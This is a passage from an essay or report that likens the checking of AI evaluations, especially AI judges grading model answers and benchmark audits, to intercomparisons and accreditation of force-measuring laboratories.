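Intercomparisons are easier for judges than for force sensors, because teams can exchange exact copies of the answers, while a sensor may change during transport. Kaplan stored every answer and later had a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grade half of the answers from the main model versions on a scale from one to seven. The second judge detected a small shift in Llama that the first had missed, but it missed a change in how often Qwen complied with harmful requests, which the first had found.

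Some outside scrutiny of AI evaluation already exists. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described Epoch AI's initiative to audit benchmarks. Later in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Epoch had graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to reach a verdict on four others.

These reviews assess a test rather than the team that uses it, so they are more like a check on a reference material than the accreditation of a laboratory. An accreditation body would also have to examine how a team calibrates its judge, which models the calibration covers and how the team notices changes. This could be done for AI judges, but it would be harder than assessing a force laboratory. An assessor can check in seconds whether 2,000 kN is above the upper end of a range, but deciding whether a new model belongs to a calibrated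 population takes judgement and probably new labels. The accreditation would also need frequent renewal as new models appear.

An intercomparison can also mislead when all the teams use judges that miss the same mistakes, because their results will agree and all be too high. The teams should therefore include some answers with labels from experts or an independent check, so that they can compare their results with a reference as well as with one another.
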